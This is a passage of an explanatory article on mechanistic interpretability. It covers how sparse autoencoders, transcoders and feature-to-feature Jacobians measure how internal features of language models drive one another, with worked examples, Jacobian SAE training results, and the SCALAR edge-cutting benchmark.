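# Measuring how internal features of a neural network drive one another, using Jacobians

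## What does it mean for one internal feature to drive another?

A language model predicts the next word of a text using long lists of numbers that nobody set by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the model computes with them. Much of their recent work splits a model's internal state into *features*, which are directions that often match something a person can name, such as Polish surnames. They can then ask which features in later layers would change, and by how much, if a feature in an early layer were weaker. Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives, give an approximate answer for thousands of pairs of features at once.

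### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A layer's output stays in the stream for later layers to use, unless another layer cancels it.

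The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The attention pattern is the set of weights that fixes how much comes from which token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time and computes

MLP(x) = V φ(Ux + b) + b′

Here x is the input vector, U and V are weight matrices, b and b′ are constant vectors, and φ is a simple curved or bent function that acts on each number separately. The entries of φ(Ux + b) are the layer's neurons. Because φ is the only nonlinear part of the MLP, much of what follows depends on its slope.

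### Why researchers rewrite activations as features

Individual neurons are poor units for describing what drives what, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that this results from superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. Any one neuron then takes part in many features. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. One could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing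 the model's behavior, so a single coordinate need not mean anything.

The remedy is to learn a dictionary, a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one activation vector. In an early case, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder first gives every feature in the dictionary a number, the encoder score:

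p = Ex + b

A rule then turns the scores p into activations z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Dz + b′

Each column dᵢ of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training adjusts the matrices so that x̂ is close to x and few features are active.

Three rules for the middle step are in common use. The table shows what each does to the same four made-up scores.

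| Rule | Which scores survive | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 become |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive score | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | the k largest positive scores | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 1 | every score above the feature's own threshold | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU is the oldest of these in SAE work. It requires a training penalty on the sum of the activations, because otherwise too many features stay on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that this penalty shrinks every activation toward zero, including those that should be large. TopK needs no such penalty because it fixes the number of active features directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, argue for JumpReLU because a feature's score is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent, and ReLU then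 treats the feature as active. Lowering the bias b removes these false positives but also understates the feature when it is present. JumpReLU's separate threshold removes them without changing the large scores. Both newer rules are in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual models, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

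These dictionaries are big. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies a much smaller public pair for the model Pythia-70M, in which 16 of 32,768 features are active at each token.

The two SAEs of that pair also leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance of their layers unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Changing a feature cannot alter the leftover part, x − x̂, so a map of connections between features covers only the portion of the model's state that the dictionary captures.

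### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model. To describe what an MLP layer does, a researcher can train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, but the two sets of features are still connected through all the layer's neurons. A transcoder replaces the layer. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its output Dz + b′ has to match the layer's output, MLP(x), instead of x. It is in effect a much wider MLP in which only a few neurons, its features, are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

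*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) argues for transcoders because, with two SAEs and a real MLP between them, the effect of one feature on another has to be worked out separately for each input. An experiment on one input might show that an upstream feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some feature after the MLP. It wouldn't show whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish feature could be active on another input without activating it. Two transcoder features are connected by the same fixed weight for all inputs, at least along the direct path through the residual stream.

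Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. The three researchers looked at 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. That is a small sample, and they were judging their own method. The larger drawback of transcoders is that the connections are those of the transcoder, and the original MLP may compute the same output differently.

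### From two dictionaries to one matrix

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and several outputs is the table of all its partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed.

A Jacobian between features therefore needs a function from features to features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, build one from an SAE on each side of an MLP layer. They decode the activations of the first SAE into a vector, run the layer on that vector, and encode the result with the second SAE:

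upstream activations → decode → run the layer → encode → downstream activations

*Upstream* refers to the features before the layer, whose activations one changes, and *downstream* to the features after it, whose response one measures. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole sequence is the product of the derivatives of its steps. The decoder and the encoder are linear apart from the activation rule, so the product is short:

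W = E J D

D is the decoder of the upstream SAE, J is the Jacobian of the layer alone, and E is the encoder of the downstream SAE. A single entry is

Wⱼᵢ = eⱼ · (J dᵢ)

where eⱼ is row j of E. Reading from the right, one more unit of upstream feature i shifts the layer's input along dᵢ, J converts that shift into a shift of the output, and the dot product with eⱼ gives the resulting change in the score of downstream feature j.

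For example, suppose dᵢ = (1, 0), the first column of J is (0.5, 2), and eⱼ = (2, 1). Then the shift in the output is J dᵢ = (0.5, 2), and Wⱼᵢ = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3. Near this input, a small increase in feature i raises the score of feature j by three times that amount.

For an MLP, J equals V times a diagonal matrix of neuron slopes times U. The slopes φ′(Ux + b) depend on x, so J and W change with the input. Each feature-to-feature Jacobian is specific to one token in one text and to the activation values at which we take the derivative, called the *linearization point*. With two dictionaries of 32,000 features, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but so few features are active at once that the useful entries take little compute.

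Definitions differ slightly between papers. Li takes the derivative of the encoder score, which exists for every downstream feature, active or not. Farnik and colleagues take the derivative of the activation after TopK, so the Jacobian rows for inactive features are zero. For an active feature the two derivatives are equal, because TopK passes its score through unchanged.

The function between the two features also varies. Li uses a whole transformer block, attention and MLP together, with the other tokens held fixed. The residual stream passes straight through the block, so J is the identity matrix plus whatever the layers contribute. An entry of W can therefore be large just because both dictionaries contain nearly the same direction, even if the layers contribute nothing to it. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct path along the residual stream is the identity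 (ignoring normalization), so J drops out and W reduces to the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This is the fixed weight that Dunefsky and colleagues sought, and an example of what Elhage and colleagues had called virtual weights.

### Edges

A derivative measures sensitivity. It is silent on how much the upstream feature is contributing at the moment, since a feature with a steep slope and an activation of zero contributes nothing. The usual measure of contribution multiplies the two:

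edge from i to j = uᵢ × Wⱼᵢ

where uᵢ is the activation of the upstream feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this product for the arrows in their attribution graphs, which chart the active features on one prompt and the linear effects between them. Dunefsky and colleagues know it as input-times-gradient.

The edge also predicts the effect of *ablation*, which means setting a feature's activation to zero and letting the model run on. Ablation changes the activation by −uᵢ, so to first order the downstream score should change by minus the edge. If feature i in the example above has an activation of 0.8, its edge is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and ablating it should lower the score of feature j by 2.4. Rerunning the model with the feature ablated gives the exact change, but only for that one ablation. People use the Jacobian because it estimates the effect of ablating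 each active feature, all at once.

### Two questions that share a word

Researchers use "interact" to mean two different things about features. Sometimes they mean that feature a affects feature c, which is what an edge represents. Other times they mean that a and b together affect c differently from the sum of their separate effects. The literature on feature combinations treats this as a departure from additivity, and we call it a *joint interaction*. A list of edges can miss it even if every edge is accurate.

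Suppose a downstream feature c depends on two upstream features like this:

c = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At a = b = 1, c is 2, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are both 2. Both activations are 1, so both edges are also 2, and each predicts that ablating its feature will change c by −2.

Both predictions are exactly right. Setting a to zero makes a + b − 1 zero, so c falls from 2 to 0, and the same happens with b. If we ablate both, the two edges sum to a predicted change of −4, which would put c at −2. But a ReLU can't output a negative value, so c falls only to 0 and the true change is −2.

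The gap between the true change and the summed prediction, −2 − (−4) = 2, is the joint interaction. One can get it without derivatives from four runs of the model:

c(both) − c(only a) − c(only b) + c(neither) = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2

This happens because the function behaves like a logical AND. Since c needs both features, removing either one has the same effect on c as removing both.

Now drop the ReLU and take c = 2(a + b − 1). At a = b = 1 this function has the same value and the same two derivatives as before, but ablating both features really does change it by −4. No inspection of the Jacobian at that point could tell the two functions apart. Second derivatives are no help in this case, since they are zero there for both functions. (The single ablations come out exactly right partly because of the numbers chosen. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the edge from a still predicts −2, and the true change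 is −1.)

Joint interactions occur in real models, though they are often modest. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active SAE features at one token, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behavior changed, for instance its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. They then fitted the best additive model, in which each feature has one fixed effect and the effects sum, and tested it on subsets not used in the fit. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, the additive model left some variation unexplained for the typical prompt. The unexplained share was about 2% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. It would be one third for the ReLU example above, with all four subsets equally likely.

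Adding terms for pairs of features improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 of the main settings, though there was little room for improvement. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The improvement was much larger when the researchers combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

The small percentages in Ma and colleagues' results make it plausible that sums of single effects are often a decent description, but they don't establish the same for sums of edges. Fitting an additive model to hundreds of subsets can find effects that work well on average, whereas edges come from slopes at a single point. Ma and colleagues also measured the model's output rather than the response of a particular downstream feature, where one sharp threshold can matter a great deal.

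### Why it matters that connections are few

Farnik and colleagues compare two Python functions. One takes 5 arguments and returns a single variable, and a reader can hope to understand it. The other takes 32,000 arguments and would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument had a clear name. A downstream feature that depends on the whole upstream dictionary is like the second function. A reader therefore needs features that are readable and that each depend on only a few inputs.

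Joint interactions make the difference starker. Five inputs form 10 pairs that someone might have to check, while 32,000 inputs form about 512 million.

Ordinary SAEs are trained to keep the number of active features small, but nothing in their training limits the connections between one dictionary and the next. If 32 features are active on each side of an MLP for a given token, the Jacobian has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries that can be nonzero, and in an ordinary pair of SAEs many of them are sizable. These entries are almost never exactly zero, so researchers choose a cutoff such as 0.01 and define *Jacobian sparsity* as the share of entries whose absolute value falls below it.

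A high share is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If c does not depend on a at all, the derivative is zero everywhere, but a derivative of zero at one point does not rule out that c depends on a elsewhere. For example, at a = b = 0.2, where both upstream features are weakly active, both derivatives of the ReLU function are zero, so counting connections there would give zero. Yet raising both features to 1 raises c from 0 to 2.

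## How is the Jacobian between two sets of features computed?

The matrix W = E J D is very large. Farnik and colleagues penalize its entries while they train their dictionaries, so they need to recompute it for every batch of text. A typical batch holds about 1,000 tokens, each with its own W. With about 32,000 features on each side of the layer, a batch has 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or roughly a trillion, which would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

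### Keeping only the active features

Only the entries that connect one active feature to another need to be kept. With k = 32, there are 1,024 of these per token, a millionth of the full matrix. The whole batch then has about a million entries, or 4 megabytes.

The reduction is exact only if all the other entries are zero. The entries for inactive downstream features are zero because the encoder ends with TopK. However, the entries for inactive upstream features can be nonzero, because the decoder is an ordinary matrix and adding a little of any of its 32,000 directions to the layer's input will usually change the output. Each of the 32 active rows would then have 32,000 nonzero entries, or about a million per token in all.

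Farnik and colleagues solve this by adding a TopK step at the front of the map, before the decoder. The incoming activations already have at most k nonzero values, so the step leaves them unchanged. But its derivative is 1 for selected features and 0 for all others, so the Jacobian's columns for inactive features become zero, as required.

The justification is that switching on one more feature would leave k + 1 active, which the upstream SAE can't produce. This is reasonable, but an inactive feature could still grow enough to displace the weakest active one, and the derivative at the current point doesn't reflect that.

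TopK also activates the same number of features at every token, so each token's block of the Jacobian has the same shape and a graphics card can process a whole batch at once. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active features varies between tokens. The published code for Jacobian SAEs relies on TopK for this reason.

### The formula for a standard MLP

Standard software can differentiate the map automatically, but it would need k separate passes to fill the block for one token. For a standard MLP, one can instead work out the answer by hand. Write h = Ux + b for the inputs to the neurons, and follow a small increase in upstream feature i:

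1. The decoder shifts the layer's input along dᵢ.
2. The input weights turn this into a shift U dᵢ of the neurons' inputs.
3. Each neuron n multiplies its part of the shift by its own slope, φ′(hₙ).
4. The output weights V and the encoder row eⱼ convert the result into a change in the score of downstream feature j.

Multiplying the steps together gives

Wⱼᵢ = Σₙ (eⱼV)ₙ × φ′(hₙ) × (U dᵢ)ₙ

Each entry is therefore a sum over neurons. A neuron contributes a lot if feature i strongly affects its input, the slope of its activation function is large, and its output strongly affects the score of feature j. Fixed weights determine the effects on the neuron's input and on feature j's score, so for a given pair of active features only the slopes depend on the text.

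To get all the active pairs at once, let Eₐ hold the k active encoder rows and Dₐ the k active decoder columns. Then

Wₐ = (EₐV) diag(φ′(h)) (UDₐ)

where diag(φ′(h)) is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Computing this takes three matrix multiplications: one for each bracket and one to combine them. Multiplying by the diagonal matrix only rescales rows, which is cheap.

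Multiplying in the order the brackets show reduces the computation. In a model with 1,000-entry vectors and 4,000 neurons, this order takes about 260 million multiplications per token when k = 32, whereas computing the layer's full Jacobian J first would take 4 billion.

A small case shows the formula at work. Take two neurons with φ(h) = h²/2 for positive h, so that the slope of each neuron equals its input. Let the biases be zero and let the matrices be

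| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dₐ (decoder columns) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| U (input weights) | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| V (output weights) | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Eₐ (encoder rows) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two upstream features have activations 2 and 1. The neurons' inputs are then 2 and 2 − 1 = 1, and these are also their slopes. EₐV has rows (1, 0) and (2, −1), and UDₐ has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1). Scaling the rows of UDₐ by the slopes gives (2, 0) and (1, −1), and multiplying by EₐV gives

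Wₐ = rows (2, 0) and (3, 1)

The first downstream feature does not respond to the second upstream feature at all, and the other three pairs are connected.

We can check the first column by running the layer. At activations 2 and 1, the neurons output 2 and 0.5, and the downstream scores are 2 and 3.5. Raising the first activation to 2.1 changes the neuron outputs to 2.205 and 0.605, and the scores to 2.205 and 3.805. The scores rise by 0.205 and 0.305, compared with the 0.2 and 0.3 predicted by the formula. The difference comes from the curvature of φ.

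### Gated MLPs

This formula covers GPT-2 and the Pythia models, but most recent language models have a different kind of MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe the gated version that is standard in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. It projects the input twice and multiplies the results:

MLP(x) = V (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G and U are two matrices of input weights, σ is a curved function such as SiLU or GELU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Call the two projections g = Gx and h = Ux. Each neuron's output is then σ(gₙ) × hₙ, and a feature can change it through either factor. The product rule gives one term for each:

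Wₐ = (EₐV) [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ h) GDₐ + diag(σ(g)) UDₐ]

The extra term costs one more matrix multiplication, four in place of three.

A neuron with g = 4 and h = 3 has an output of about 12, since σ(g) is nearly equal to g for large positive values. If one unit of a feature adds 1 to g and 0.5 to h, the output changes at a rate of about 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. If h were 30, the rate would be about 32. In a standard MLP with GELU neurons, a neuron can't amplify a feature's effect in this way, because GELU's slope never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1.

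For strongly active neurons, the two terms nearly combine into one. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when g is positive and the two projections are of similar size, the neuron responds mainly to one direction in its input. This direction is the sum of the neuron's rows in U and G if h is positive, and the U row minus the G row if h is negative. The average over 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this prediction. A feature thus drives such a neuron about in proportion to how well dᵢ lines up with that direction.

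Nobody appears to have published feature-to-feature Jacobians between two SAEs around a gated MLP. Farnik and colleagues implemented them only for standard MLPs and expected the extension to be "fairly easy". The formula supports that expectation, at least for the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski already compute the Jacobian of the gated layer alone for Gemma, to compare the layer's slopes with those of a transcoder, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses it to measure how much such a layer stretches small changes in its input. The remaining steps are to multiply this Jacobian by an encoder on one side and a decoder on the other, and to use the result in a training run.

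### LayerNorm and the skip connection

Farnik and colleagues place the upstream dictionary right at the input of the MLP. Before that point, the model has already passed the residual stream through LayerNorm, a step that puts each vector on a standard scale. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, wanted both dictionaries on the residual stream itself. The function between them is then

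x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

and both the normalization and the added x enter the derivative.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result. Every output entry therefore depends on every input entry, and the Jacobian is a full matrix that differs from token to token. A function that acts on each entry separately has a diagonal Jacobian, with one number per entry. For GPT-2 Small, with vectors of 768 entries and texts of 1,024 tokens, Fillingham and colleagues list 768 megabytes for LayerNorm's Jacobians and 3 megabytes for those of an elementwise function. (The larger figure looks too low. At four bytes per number, 1,024 × 768 × 768 entries come to about 2.4 gigabytes.)

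They judged this too much for a training loop and replaced LayerNorm with an elementwise function called DynamicTanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The values α, β and γ are learned. The slope is αγ(1 − tanh²(αx)), which fits into the closed form as one more diagonal matrix.

Removing LayerNorm means that the Jacobian describes an altered model. This matters little for Fillingham and colleagues' main test model, a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters that they fine-tuned for the purpose. But to study an existing large model, researchers would first have to retrain it without LayerNorm, and the retrained model would differ slightly from the original.

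The replacement may not be necessary, since memory is a problem only if one stores the whole matrix. One can apply LayerNorm's Jacobian to a decoder direction dᵢ without storing the matrix, by subtracting the average of dᵢ's entries, removing the part of dᵢ that points along the normalized input, dividing by the input's standard deviation and rescaling. This takes a few thousand operations per feature in GPT-2 Small.

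The added x is the skip connection, the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP. Its derivative is the identity matrix I, so the full formula becomes

Wₐ = Eₐ (I + V diag(φ′(h)) U diag(DyT′(x))) Dₐ

The skip connection adds EₐDₐ to the Jacobian. Its entries are the dot products between downstream encoder rows and upstream decoder columns, and they are the same for every text. In the small example, without normalization, EₐDₐ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so adding it changes the Jacobian's rows from (2, 0) and (3, 1) to (3, 0) and (4, 2). The weakest nonzero entry doubles from 1 to 2, although the MLP's contribution is unchanged. Fillingham and colleagues compute the two parts separately before adding them. Keeping the parts separate shows what the MLP contributes.

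### Forward and backward passes

Outside training, a closed form is often unnecessary. Automatic differentiation can compute the product of the Jacobian J and a single direction for any part of a model, including gates, LayerNorm and attention, without storing J. Not having to store J matters most for attention, where the output at one token depends on many other tokens. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of a self-attention layer in GPT-2 Small would take up 2.25 terabytes.

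A forward derivative carries an upstream direction dᵢ through the model to give J dᵢ. Multiplying this by the encoder E gives column i of W, the effect of feature i on every downstream feature. A backward derivative carries an encoder row eⱼ back through the model to give eⱼJ. Multiplying this by the decoder D gives row j of W, the effect of every upstream feature on downstream feature j.

Forward passes are suited to predicting the effects of changing a feature. Li uses them for this and keeps the rows of inactive downstream features, because an upstream change may turn some of them on. In the Pythia-70M pair, 16 forward passes give the effects of the 16 active upstream features on all 32,768 downstream features, a total of 524,288 entries. Computing the same entries with backward passes would take 32,768 passes.

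The 16 columns can also be reused to estimate the effects of other changes. The predicted effect of halving a feature's activation is half that of ablating it, and the predicted effect of ablating several features is the sum of their individual predicted effects. However, for the modest numbers of changes that Li timed on a data-center graphics card, rerunning the block was faster and gave exact answers.

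To find out why a particular downstream feature is active, we can cover every possible upstream cause with a single backward pass, whereas we would need a separate forward pass for each candidate. The same is true when we trace why a model prefers one word over another.

Computing the k × k block that Farnik and colleagues need takes k passes in either direction. Their closed form avoids these separate passes. Training also has to differentiate the penalty, and the closed form makes this easier because Wₐ is then an ordinary product of matrices like those elsewhere in the network.

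### What the Jacobian adds to training time

Farnik and colleagues trained ten Jacobian SAE pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M, using 100 million tokens and an RTX 3090 gaming graphics card for each run. Training took an average of 72 minutes for a pair and 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, with a standard deviation under 30 seconds in both cases.

Much of the difference comes from training a second SAE. Training two ordinary SAEs one after the other would take 66 minutes, so by this estimate the Jacobian adds about 6 minutes, or 9%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because two separate runs would each run the language model to collect activations, whereas a pair trained together can share them. The two largest multiplications in the closed form also grow in proportion to k, the number of active features, so going from 32 to 128 would make the Jacobian take about four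 times as much compute.

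## Can dictionaries be trained so that each feature depends on few others?

The fast formula for the active block of the Jacobian makes it practical to penalize connections during training, as Farnik and colleagues do in their Jacobian SAEs.

### A penalty on the Jacobian

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of TopK SAEs, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. Training minimizes

loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Wⱼᵢ|

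MSE is the mean squared error, and ŷ is the second SAE's reconstruction of y. The sum runs over all entries of the Jacobian for one token. At most k² entries can be nonzero, so the last term is λ times the average absolute value in the active block. A larger λ makes the entries smaller but the reconstruction worse. At λ = 0, the two SAEs train independently, as ordinary SAEs do.

An L1 penalty, which sums absolute values, favors a few large entries over many medium-sized ones. Suppose a layer leaves a two-dimensional input unchanged, the encoder rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the decoder directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). All four entries of W then have an absolute value of 0.71, for a total of 2.84. If the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, two entries are 1 and two are 0, for a total of 2. Either pair of directions can rebuild any vector in the plane, so the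 L1 penalty can favor one dictionary over another that reconstructs about equally well. A penalty on squared entries couldn't distinguish the two cases, since the squares sum to about 2 in both.

Farnik and colleagues first tried passing the first SAE's reconstruction x̂ through the MLP and training the second SAE on the result. This was unstable because the second SAE's training data shifted whenever the first SAE changed, and was meaningless early in training. They switched to training the second SAE on the MLP's real outputs. They also raised λ gradually over the first 5% of training.

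### Results on Pythia

The main experiments use layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with 32 active features per token and about 65,000 features in each dictionary. After training on 300 million tokens, Farnik and colleagues measured the Jacobian on 10 million more, which gave about 10 billion pairs of active features. A much smaller share of entries exceeded the cutoffs they tried in Jacobian SAEs than in ordinary SAEs, though they show these shares only in a bar chart. Within a Jacobian SAE, the entries for half of the feature pairs averaged less than 0.0007 in absolute value, while the largest entries among their published examples were about 0.4.

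The best value of λ was about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M. With λ at 0.5, Pythia-410M's Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and replacing the model's activations with reconstructions hurt its predictions only slightly more. In the two smaller models, all the quality measures worsened once λ went above 1. At λ = 1, reconstruction was generally worse in the middle layers than near the start or end of the model, and the researchers suspect that each layer needs its own tuning.

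Nearly all the lost quality was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the penalty on W = E J D can shrink the output SAE's encoder E but not the input SAE's decoder D. Training keeps every column of D at length 1, so those columns can only change direction. The easiest way to make the entries of W smaller may therefore be to shrink E, which makes the output SAE's activations too small and damages its reconstruction.

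The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. To measure this, the researchers had a language model write an explanation of each feature from the texts that activate it most. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other texts would activate the feature. Scores for the two kinds of SAE were very similar on every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M and every layer of Pythia-70M.

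This test covers features one at a time and doesn't show whether the connections between them make sense. To check that, the researchers looked at the pairs with the largest average entries and published five. In one, both features are active on words such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. In another, both respond to "non-", in a third to text about food service, and in a fourth to German proper nouns. The two features differ clearly only in the fifth pair, where the upstream feature is strongest on "may" or "would" after "there", and the downstream one also responds to "there" itself.

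In four of the five pairs, the MLP takes in a concept and outputs more of the same concept. This is plausible, but it shows little about how the layer combines several inputs into something new. The researchers call the pairs "generally interpretable" and leave a proper study of them to later work.

### Fewer connections or smaller ones?

The penalty falls if all the entries become smaller, even if no connection disappears. For example, one could in principle halve the output SAE's encoder weights and biases and double its decoder weights. Every downstream activation and every Jacobian entry would then be half as large, but the reconstruction would be the same. Halving the input SAE's decoder weights and doubling its encoder weights and biases would also halve the Jacobian entries without changing the reconstruction.

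Keeping the decoder columns at length 1 blocks both versions. The Jacobian's entries can still shrink if reconstruction gets worse, and a little shrinkage will usually lower the total loss. If the output SAE's scale is already the best for reconstruction, making its activations 1% smaller lowers the penalty by 1% but adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, because the added error grows with the square of the shrinkage. Gao and colleagues object to a similar shrinking of activations in ReLU SAEs.

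The usual measure of Jacobian sparsity can't separate shrinkage from the loss of connections, because both reduce the number of entries above a cutoff. Here are four made-up entries before and after each kind of change:

| Change | Entries | Sum | Largest entry | Number above 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| All halved | 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
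| Concentrated | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The size of the largest entry distinguishes uniform shrinkage of the Jacobian from concentration in fewer entries. In an appendix, Farnik and colleagues run a more general version of this check on layer 4 of Pythia-70M, computing Lp norms, (Σ|Wⱼᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for several values of p. A norm with a low p reflects all the entries, whereas one with a high p depends mostly on the largest. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms at about the same rate. Farnik and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian shrinks slightly, but that most of the change comes from concentration in fewer entries.

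### The random-weights control

A dictionary method might find neat structure even in an untrained network. Farnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary SAEs got about the same automatic interpretability scores on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. They therefore repeated their experiment on Pythia models with weights reset to random values.

The trained models had much sparser Jacobians than the random ones with both kinds of SAE. Switching from ordinary SAEs to Jacobian SAEs, which add the penalty, also brought a much larger relative improvement in the trained models. The researchers take this as evidence that Jacobian sparsity reflects structure the model learned in training.

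Scale again complicates the comparison between trained and random models. If training only shrank an MLP's output to a tenth, every entry of the Jacobian would also be a tenth as large, since the unit-length decoders can't compensate. Far fewer entries would then exceed a fixed cutoff, so the trained layer would look sparser even though it had learned nothing. Scale could also affect the larger relative improvement, because the penalty's effect at a fixed cutoff depends on how large the entries were to begin with. Farnik and colleagues report Lp norms comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, but not trained models with random ones.

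A better measure would divide each edge (activation times derivative) by the downstream feature's activation. If the MLP's output shrinks to a tenth of its size, the edge and the downstream activation shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio also stays the same if only one feature's scale changes, a change that would distort even a comparison of norms.

If the control result held under such a measure, it would show that trained MLPs have structure that makes dictionaries with few connections possible. It still wouldn't show that the layer uses the connections in a given dictionary.

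### Cutting edges to see what matters

Counting small derivatives is an indirect way to find out how many connections a model needs. Another is to cut connections and see whether the model's predictions change. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea, called SCALAR, which works as follows for a pair of SAEs:

1. Rank all the possible edges. The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from zero to the observed activations, and combines the results from 576 samples of the training data.
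2. Keep only the top n edges. For each downstream feature, set every upstream feature not connected to it to zero, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, and record the activation of that one downstream feature.
3. Assemble the recorded activations, decode them, and run the rest of the model. Compare its predictions with those of the original model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.
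4. Repeat for many values of n, plot the divergence against n, and take the area under the curve.

A small area means the predictions stay close to the original with few edges, so lower scores are better. The procedure is slow because each downstream feature needs its own run with its own set of inputs. Scoring one pair on 50 prompts took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. The toy model had 216,000 parameters and was trained on Shakespeare, and each dictionary had 512 features, with 10 active at a time.

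The absolute score is the area itself, and the relative score is the area divided by the number of possible edges. The two scores can rank dictionaries differently. Suppose one pair of SAEs has 100 possible edges, and the divergence falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with 40 edges. A second pair has 600 possible edges, and its divergence reaches 0 with 60.

| | First pair | Second pair |
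|---|---|---|
| Possible edges | 100 | 600 |
| Edges needed | 40 | 60 |
| Absolute score | 20 | 30 |
| Relative score | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The first pair has the better absolute score, and the second has the better relative score. Fillingham and colleagues recognize that both scores can mislead. Adding features that are never active improves the relative score without changing anything else, while the absolute score can favor small dictionaries with dense connections. But for someone reading the resulting circuit, the number of edges needed matters more than the number possible.

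### Jacobian SAEs on the benchmark

Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs around each of the toy model's four MLPs with 12 values of λ, and kept the one with the best score in each layer. Since they chose λ by the same score that they report, the comparison leans in the Jacobian SAEs' favor. The results were still mixed:

| Layer | Ordinary TopK SAEs | Jacobian SAEs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
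| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | 14% worse |

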